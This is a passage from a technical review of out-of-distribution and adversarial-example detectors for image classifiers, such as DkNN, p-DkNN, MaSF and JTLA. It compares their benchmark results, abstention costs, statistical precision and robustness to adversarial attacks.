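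Dziedzic and colleagues present these results as curves. They describe p-DkNN as about equal to JTLA on MNIST, about equal to DkNN on SVHN, and slightly worse than both on CIFAR-10. It does better than Trust Score on all three. For natural OOD images, p-DkNN does not clearly beat both JTLA and DkNN on any of the three datasets, so the paper's conclusion that it performs best "in most cases" is too generous there. Its clearer wins are on images altered to fool the network.

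Trust Score performs surprisingly poorly in the image experiments, given that it rejected nearly all the distant points in the Gaussian experiment. The image experiments have a different number of dimensions, use a different kind of OOD input and omit the hull check, so it is unclear which difference is responsible. The Deep Mahalanobis detector outperforms all of these methods on MNIST, but it has the advantage of being tuned on OOD examples.

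### Scoring mistakes and OOD inputs together

A real stream of images contains both ID images that the network would mislabel and OOD images that no label fits. The two kinds of failure can be counted together. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images come from FashionMNIST and 100 are notMNIST letters, and every accepted letter counts as an error. The rates above give:

| Method | Correct labels | Wrong labels on clothing | Letters labelled | Clothing rejected | Selective accuracy |
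|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 772 | 45 | 77 | 83 | 86.3% |
| DkNN | 766 | 52 | 41 | 82 | 89.1% |
| p-DkNN | 773 | 44 | 41 | 83 | 90.1% |

Without abstention, the plain network's accuracy on this mixture would be 81.5%. DkNN and p-DkNN accept almost the same number of letters, so most of the gap between them comes from ordinary mistakes on clothing, which a comparison of OOD detection alone would not show.

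The ranking changes with the dataset. If the mixture instead has 10% CIFAR-10 photographs and 90% SVHN or GTSRB images, DkNN comes first, with 91.4% on SVHN and 94.6% on GTSRB, compared with 90.2% and 93.8% for p-DkNN. Selective accuracy also drops when more of the inputs are OOD. If half of the images in the clothing example are letters, it falls to 65% for p-DkNN and 51% for softmax confidence.

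One can calculate such figures for any mixture from three numbers, the ID pass rate C, the selective accuracy A on ID images and the OOD pass rate F. If a share π of the inputs is OOD,

selective accuracy on the mixture = (1 − π)CA / [(1 − π)C + πF]

A paper that reports C, A and F therefore lets readers use their own estimate of π. One that reports only AUROC does not.

Selective accuracy still ignores the cost of abstaining. Vojtěch Franc and colleagues, and separately Harikrishna Narasimhan and colleagues, have studied how a classifier should reject its likely mistakes and OOD inputs at the same time. The best rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let a wrong label on an ID input cost 1, a label on an OOD input cost b, and an abstention on an ID input cost c, while abstaining on an OOD input is free. If r(x) is the probability that the label would be wrong given that x is ID, and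 L(x) is the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), then the expected costs at x are proportional to:

- (1 − π) r(x) + π b L(x) for answering
- (1 − π) c for abstaining

The classifier should therefore abstain when

r(x) + b × π/(1 − π) × L(x) > c

With π = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0.2, L(x) is divided by 9. A blurred digit with r = 0.4 and L = 0.5 has a total of 0.46, mostly from the risk of a mistake. A letter that looks like an 8, with r = 0.01 and L = 5, has a total of 0.57, mostly from the likelihood ratio. An input with r = 0.15 and L = 0.9 has a total of 0.25, so the classifier should abstain even though neither term alone reaches 0.2.

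A score that captures only one of the two terms can't follow this rule. The distance to the k-th neighbour mainly reflects L(x), because it estimates how rare such an input is in ID data. p-DkNN's t-tests mainly address r(x), because they test whether rival classes are at a similar distance. p-DkNN's main source of evidence about L(x) was the hull check, which the image experiments leave out. This may partly explain why p-DkNN does well on the clothing mixture, which has many ordinary mistakes, but doesn't detect OOD inputs much better than DkNN.

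### MaSF's benchmark and its cost

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF only as an OOD detector, so they don't report selective accuracy. They compare it with softmax confidence and three detectors that use many layers. Deep Mahalanobis measures Mahalanobis distances to class means, ResFlow replaces these distances with a learned density, and GRAM detects unusual products of channel responses. Deep Mahalanobis and ResFlow are normally tuned on OOD examples, but in this comparison they are tuned on images altered to fool the network.

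Each network faced three OOD datasets. Two were collections of everyday photographs, TinyImageNet and LSUN, and the third was SVHN, or CIFAR-10 for networks trained on SVHN. Averaging the published rates over the three gives the following detection rates at 5% false rejections:

| Network and training data | Softmax confidence | Deep Mahalanobis | ResFlow | GRAM | MaSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
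| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.5% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.1% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 94.1% | 91.6% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 74.1% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 37.1% | 89.8% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 56.3% | 74.0% | 90.7% | 94.7% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 78.0% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 46.8% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |

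MaSF has the best mean and the best worst-case result. Its lowest result on any OOD dataset is 83.7%, compared with 80.4% for GRAM. It beats GRAM in 12 of the 18 comparisons, loses five and ties one.

These scores come from the version of MaSF that calibrates on training images and has no guarantee. The valid version matched it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but Haroush and colleagues left CIFAR-100 out of that comparison because it has too few held-out images per class. The valid version therefore has no results for the two networks on which MaSF's detection rate was lowest or nearly lowest.

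A larger concern is that much of the 96.4% could depend on how the benchmark resizes its OOD photographs rather than on what they show. CIFAR images are tiny, so larger photographs must be shrunk or cropped before the network can process them, and the main benchmark shrinks them. When Haroush and colleagues used cropped LSUN photographs instead, MaSF's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 47.8% for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and from 98.2% to 59.9% for the ResNet. GRAM's rates fell less, to 60.5% and 63.6%. Both detectors use early layers, which may respond to traces that shrinking leaves in the fine pixel pattern.

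Photographs of places were even harder to detect. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, MaSF detected 21.7% of images from the Places365 collection, while softmax confidence detected 28.3%.

MaSF's clearest advantage over GRAM is its cost. The researchers timed both on MobileNet-V2, a network intended for small devices, running on a graphics processor:

| Computation | Time per image | Relative to the network |
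|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 12.4 ms | 1 |
| MaSF | 11.6 ms | 0.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.7 ms | 2.3 |
| GRAM | 393.6 ms | 31.6 |

MaSF roughly doubles the total time if it runs after the network, though the two can partly overlap. The measurement excludes MaSF's p-value lookup, and the Mahalanobis figure excludes the extra passes through the network that Deep Mahalanobis used in the benchmark. Keeping a random 10% of the channels would in theory cut MaSF's time by a further factor of ten.

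The timings don't include any nearest-neighbour method, but one can estimate its storage needs. The first convolutional layer of JTLA's MNIST network outputs 21,632 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, that layer's representations of 60,000 training digits take up about 5.2 GB. An exact search compares a new digit with all 60,000 representations. After JTLA's projection to 53 numbers, the same layer needs about 13 MB.

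### Larger and harder benchmarks

Choices such as shrinking or cropping make results from different papers hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, put together a common benchmark with fixed datasets and nearly 40 methods. It divides OOD images into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from ID images, and far-OOD, which are easier:

| ID dataset | ID test images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
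|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | 45,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

A fourth benchmark uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to save computation. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues removed over 1,000 images from each of TinyImageNet and Places365 because the images showed objects from the ID classes. They also supply separate OOD images for tuning, with classes that don't occur in the OOD test sets. Earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the test images, which makes the results look too good.

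The near-OOD and far-OOD groups for CIFAR are based on what the images show. ImageNet has too many classes for that, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The large gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen.

Most of the pairs in p-DkNN's main comparison are far-OOD by the CIFAR standard. House numbers and photographs, for example, differ in both content and texture, yet p-DkNN accepts more than a third of the photographs. MaSF's benchmark includes TinyImageNet, which OpenOOD classifies as near-OOD for CIFAR, but only with the images shrunk.

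Zhang and colleagues found that no single method is best on all datasets. More recent results for neighbour-based and multi-layer detectors are consistent with this. In Heng and Soh's 2025 experiments on ImageNet, the plain distance to the k-th neighbour helped to find new classes for one network but was worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes. DROOD's 2025 improvement over MaSF is limited to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The original experiments with p-DkNN and MaSF don't include ImageNet, so they don't directly show how either would rank there.

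Scaling up to ImageNet would cause problems for both MaSF and p-DkNN. OpenOOD reserves 5,000 ID images for tuning on ImageNet, or about five per class. If MaSF used them for calibration, its smallest class-conditional p-value would be 1/6, so a valid test at α = 0.05 would never abstain. Ranking the score for the predicted class among all 5,000 images would avoid this but lose the guarantee for each class. p-DkNN would have to compare 499,500 pairs of classes at each layer, and a tie with one rival class would barely change its average over all 999.

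OpenOOD also includes a "full-spectrum" test, which adds altered images of known classes, such as a blurry photograph of a dog, to the ID test set. A detector should accept these images, but Zhang and colleagues report that this is difficult for all current approaches. Tests of whether an input is ID have the new-camera problem here too, and a more powerful test will wrongly reject more of these images.

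Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that near-OOD images matter more in practice. In 2026 they tested their own training method on four such problems, including dog breeds and eye diseases absent from the training data. The method had the highest mean AUROC, 0.93, compared with 0.68 for softmax confidence. On the eye images, however, 73% of the OOD images still passed at 95% coverage, versus 91% for softmax confidence.

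None of the ten baselines searches for neighbours or combines p-values from several layers, so the comparison doesn't show how well methods that do would perform. On the dog breeds, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.88 with the energy score, which uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, but the row for the largest logit alone has an AUROC of 0.58. With m classes, that logarithm is at least the largest logit and at most ln m above it, so the two scores usually rank images similarly. The gap suggests that the two rows come from different networks, in which case some of the new method's lead may not come from the method.

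### How precise the reported scores are

Conformal calibration replaces each score with its rank among the calibration scores. This doesn't improve how well a detector ranks inputs, and AUROC changes only where new ties appear. Calibration can, however, be used to express how much a reported score depends on which examples happened to be in a finite test set.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, showed how the false rejection rate varies with the images drawn for calibration. They split more than 530,000 extra SVHN images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, and for each set measured the false rejection rate of a nominal 10% test on all the remaining images. The rates followed a distribution close to Beta(1000, 9001), as the theory predicts. Its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so about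 95% of such sets give a true rate between 9.4% and 10.6%.

The same variation affects benchmark scores, because researchers estimate false rejection rates from a limited number of ID test images. Novello and colleagues therefore propose conformal versions of AUROC and of the false positive rate, which adjust each measured false rejection rate upward using the method of Bates and colleagues. The corrected AUROC is lower because each detection rate is now paired with a higher false rejection rate.

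A simpler bound gives an idea of the size of the correction. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true false rejection rate exceeds the measured one by at most

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

at every cut-off at once, where n is the number of ID test images and δ is at most 1/2. Raising every false rejection rate by ε shifts the whole curve sideways by that amount, so AUROC falls by at most ε. For δ = 0.1, this is 0.011 with the 9,000 test images of OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks and 0.005 with the 45,000 of its ImageNet benchmark. With only 200 test images, it is 0.076.

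An AUROC of 0.990 on CIFAR-10 could thus drop to 0.979. A smaller difference between two detectors can still be real, because benchmarks usually test both on the same images, and an unusually easy sample tends to help both. The bound covers only the ID images, so a small or unrepresentative OOD sample adds further error.

For these corrections, Novello and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both treat OOD inputs as positive, so their "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of ID inputs that the classifier rejects when it detects 95% of OOD inputs. The usual FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass at 95% coverage. The two rates can differ widely. If ID scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, then 25% of OOD inputs pass at 95% coverage, but detecting 95% of OOD inputs means rejecting 61% of ID inputs.

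Small test sets are still a problem in recent work. For the dog breeds, Karzanov and Detyniecki report false positive rates of 80%, 5%, 80%, 10% and 0% for their method and the four closest to it in design. These are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with only 20 images per rate. For the industrial objects, the rates are all multiples of 1/65. If the 0% rate does come from 20 images, a true rate as high as 14% would still produce it one time in 20.

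## Inputs chosen by an adversary

The OOD images in these benchmarks come from ordinary collections of photographs and letters, whereas an adversary designs inputs to get past a detector. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier mislabel it. For example, faint changes to the pixels of a 7 can make a network label it as a 1.

### Why the conformal guarantee does not help

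A conformal guarantee limits false rejections of in-distribution inputs. It doesn't limit false acceptances, which are what an adversary wants. An image altered by an adversary also isn't exchangeable with the calibration images, because the adversary chose the alteration for its effect on the network.

By choosing the input, an adversary can also defeat a test whose power is high on average. Suppose a test rejects 99.9% of random alterations to an image of a 7. An adversary who tries 5,000 independent alterations has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes, and someone who knows the network can search far more efficiently.

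As with letters, calibrating on examples from one known attack can cap the rate at which that attack's examples pass, but the cap no longer holds once the adversary changes the attack. PQ-learning covers test inputs that an adversary picks, but p-DkNN has not been proven to be a PQ-learner.

### Attacks on the network alone

Some attacks target the network's output and ignore the detector. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), the adversary looks for a wrong label while keeping every pixel within a limit ε of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.3 can turn a black pixel dark grey. PGD searches more thoroughly than FGSM, and the basic iterative method (BIM) is similar to PGD. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the adversary instead looks for the smallest overall change that produces a wrong label.

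Papernot and McDaniel measured how often the plain network and DkNN still gave the right label after these attacks, without letting either abstain:

| Attack | MNIST: network / DkNN | SVHN: network / DkNN | GTSRB: network / DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% / 54.9% | 9.3% / 28.6% | 12.3% / 22.3% |
| BIM | 0.7% / 16.8% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 80.5% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

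DkNN recovers the correct label for some altered images because many of their neighbours at the early layers still belong to the true class. This works best against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where relatively few neighbours share the network's wrong label. DkNN still mislabels more than 80% of the images altered by BIM, so it depends on low credibility to detect them.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested how many altered images each method catches, using the cut-offs from their main comparison. These are the pass rates for PGD examples, with the accuracy on the images that passed in brackets:

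| Network trained on | Softmax confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% (1.0%) | 64.6% (1.4%) | 51.8% (1.6%) |
| FashionMNIST | 100% (6.1%) | 69.3% (16.4%) | 57.5% (9.8%) |
| SVHN | 100% (3.0%) | 94.6% (3.0%) | 92.9% (3.1%) |
| GTSRB | 100% (1.2%) | 85.0% (1.8%) | 82.6% (1.6%) |

p-DkNN has the lowest pass rate in every row, but it still accepts more than half of the altered images and gives nearly all of those a wrong label. On SVHN, it even accepts altered images more often than ordinary ones, of which 90.0% pass. DkNN does the same. Neither test has any useful power there.

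Mean credibility again gives too favourable an impression. On MNIST, DkNN's mean credibility was 66% on ordinary digits and 14% on PGD examples, but almost two thirds of the PGD examples had credibility above the 5% cut-off.

Dziedzic and colleagues used JTLA's networks in their second set of experiments. They found that on MNIST and SVHN, p-DkNN detected PGD examples better than the other methods that don't train on anomalies, and on CIFAR-10 it did about as well as JTLA. The Deep Mahalanobis detector, which does train on adversarial examples, clearly outperformed p-DkNN.

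### Attacks that also target the detector

In an adaptive attack, the adversary takes the detector into account. Papernot and McDaniel, and later Dziedzic and colleagues, used a feature-based attack for this purpose. The adversary picks a guide image from another class and looks for a limited change that brings the altered image's hidden representation close to the guide's. If the representations are close, the neighbours should be similar too. Dziedzic and colleagues report these pass rates, again with accuracy in brackets:

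| Network trained on | Softmax confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 44.2% (73.2%) | 16.1% (13.3%) |
| FashionMNIST | 47.1% (0%) | 71.6% (52.3%) | 38.9% (14.6%) |
| SVHN | 70.2% (0%) | 68.6% (37.3%) | 57.1% (30.3%) |
| GTSRB | 36.2% (0%) | 51.6% (10.2%) | 45.2% (14.2%) |

p-DkNN accepts a smaller share of the altered images than DkNN on all four datasets. But on MNIST, most of the images that DkNN accepts still get the right label. Multiplying each method's pass rate by its accuracy on accepted images shows that DkNN labels 32% of the altered digits correctly and 12% wrongly, while p-DkNN labels 2% correctly and 14% wrongly. On FashionMNIST, the two methods give about the same share of wrong labels (34% and 33%), but DkNN gives far more correct ones. p-DkNN noticeably reduces wrong labels only on SVHN (from 43% to 40%) and GTSRB (from 46% to 39%).

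Softmax confidence rejects every MNIST digit altered by the feature-based attack, but only because that attack doesn't target the network's output. The same cut-off accepts 99.9% of PGD examples.

The feature-based attack is also weak against p-DkNN. On every dataset, PGD examples pass p-DkNN more often than feature-based ones, even though PGD is not designed to evade the detector. An adversary who knows about p-DkNN can still use PGD, so a good adaptive attack should pass at least as often. The feature-based figures therefore underestimate what an informed adversary could achieve, and even the PGD figures are only a lower bound.

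p-DkNN's layer weights may make it more vulnerable. On SVHN, even if all three earlier layers gave a p-value of 1 against every rival class, they would add only about 0.12 to the final p-value, which is below the cut-off of 0.15. An adversary who makes the last layer fully convincing can therefore ignore the others. This probably isn't the main reason for the high SVHN pass rate, since DkNN counts all layers equally and does no better.

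### Must a successful attack change what the image shows?

Papernot and McDaniel argued that if an adversary can only get past DkNN by turning a 7 into something that looks like a 3, then labelling it a 3 is hardly a mistake. Their feature-based attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with ε = 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN house numbers with ε = 0.1. They displayed successful examples in test-set order rather than picking them by hand, and judged that every one was either ambiguous or now showed the predicted digit. They attributed this to the attack having to change the image's neighbours at the first layer, which responds to simple visible features.

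Dziedzic and colleagues make the same claim for p-DkNN, but its strength varies across their paper. They write in the abstract that p-DkNN "forces" adaptive adversaries to make meaningful changes, in the introduction only that such changes are "more likely", and in the results section that the wrong digit is clearly visible in the background "in most cases". They illustrate this with one image and give no count.

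A feature-based attack is a poor test of the claim. The adversary makes the network's internal representation of the altered image resemble that of a guide image from the wrong class, so traces of the guide may appear even if they aren't needed to fool the detector. A better test would use an attack that doesn't require a close match to any one image.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, developed such an attack. They point out that DkNN only counts neighbours, so the adversary just needs enough of them, over all layers, to come from the wrong class. They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with its original settings and assumed that the adversary knows the network, the training data and the calibration set. Before any attack, its accuracy was 98.8%. They then compared their attack with the feature-based one:

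| Limit on the change | Accuracy after feature-based attack | Accuracy after their attack | Mean credibility of their successful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each pixel | 88.9% | 17.4% | 10% |
| About 3.5 in total | 50.0% | 0.6% | 38% |

The total is the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel changes, and the limit on it was not strict. When Sitawarin and Wagner raised the per-pixel limit to 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. Papernot and McDaniel's feature-based attack had succeeded on less than a fifth of digits at that limit, so DkNN had appeared robust mostly because that attack was weak.

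Abstaining helped, but too many adversarial examples still passed. With a credibility cut-off of 0.1, 28% of those made with a per-pixel limit of 0.2 passed, as did 43% of those made with a limit of 0.3. The same cut-off lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%, a loss of less than 8 percentage points. This loss is consistent with the conformal limit of about 10% false rejections. Sitawarin and Wagner didn't design their attack to raise credibility, and they expect simple tuning could raise it further. They still consider credibility a more robust signal than softmax confidence.

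The type of limit determined whether the changes were meaningful. With a limit on the total change, the attack often altered the digit itself, for instance by weakening the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. With a limit on each pixel, it usually spread the change over the whole image without altering what a person would see. The study therefore supports Dziedzic and colleagues only for limits on the total change, though they cite it as agreeing with them. Neither group reports asking people to label the altered images, which would be the direct way to settle the question.

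The strongest evidence against the claim for p-DkNN is its own PGD results. On SVHN, p-DkNN accepted and mislabelled 90% of the altered images. Dziedzic and colleagues give the limit on the change to each pixel as ε = 0.03, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels, but their appendix refers to the attack settings of Papernot and McDaniel, which would make it 0.05, or about 13 levels. Changes within either limit are too faint to turn most digits into others.

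### JTLA and its own adaptive attack

An altered 7 still looks like a 7, so it may not be unusual among digits in general. Raghuram and colleagues expect it to be typical of its true class but unusual for the class that the network predicts. JTLA therefore has a separate score for adversarial examples:

score = ln(largest combined value among the other classes / combined value for the predicted class)

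Each combined value is JTLA's aggregate over the layers for one class, and it is small when the neighbours' labels are unusual for that class. An altered 7 might have a value of 0.40 for class 7 and 0.01 for the predicted class 1, which gives a score of ln(0.40/0.01), or 3.7. A letter with a value of 0.02 for another class and 0.01 for the predicted class scores only 0.7, because it fits no class well. The ordinary OOD score uses only the predicted class's value, so it is 4.6 for both inputs.

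The separate score modestly improved detection in every combination that Raghuram and colleagues tried. For PGD examples with changes of at most one brightness level, average precision rose from 0.708 to 0.738 on SVHN and from 0.749 to 0.771 on CIFAR-10. Someone who expects both letters and adversarial examples would have to choose between the two scores or combine them.

Raghuram and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. Their adversary knows the network but may not know the detector's cut-off or which layers it uses. The adversary tries to replace neighbours from the true class with neighbours from the class the network ranks second, while keeping the total change small. They count an attack as successful if it changes a correct label, even if JTLA would flag the image. Their results therefore measure how well JTLA ranks altered images above ordinary ones, not how often an adversary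 trying to avoid detection would succeed.

The attack also tries to get as many neighbours from the wrong class as possible, rather than targeting JTLA's test statistic directly. JTLA can flag an image whose neighbours' labels agree more than usual, so a better-informed adversary would aim for a typical mixture of labels.

Even so, on MNIST the attack made its target, the version of JTLA that uses Fisher's rule, much worse at detecting the altered digits as the changes grew larger. The version with a joint test on all layers outperformed every other detector against the same attack. Raghuram and colleagues attribute this difference to the attack having targeted the Fisher version, so the joint test might do much worse against an attack designed for it.
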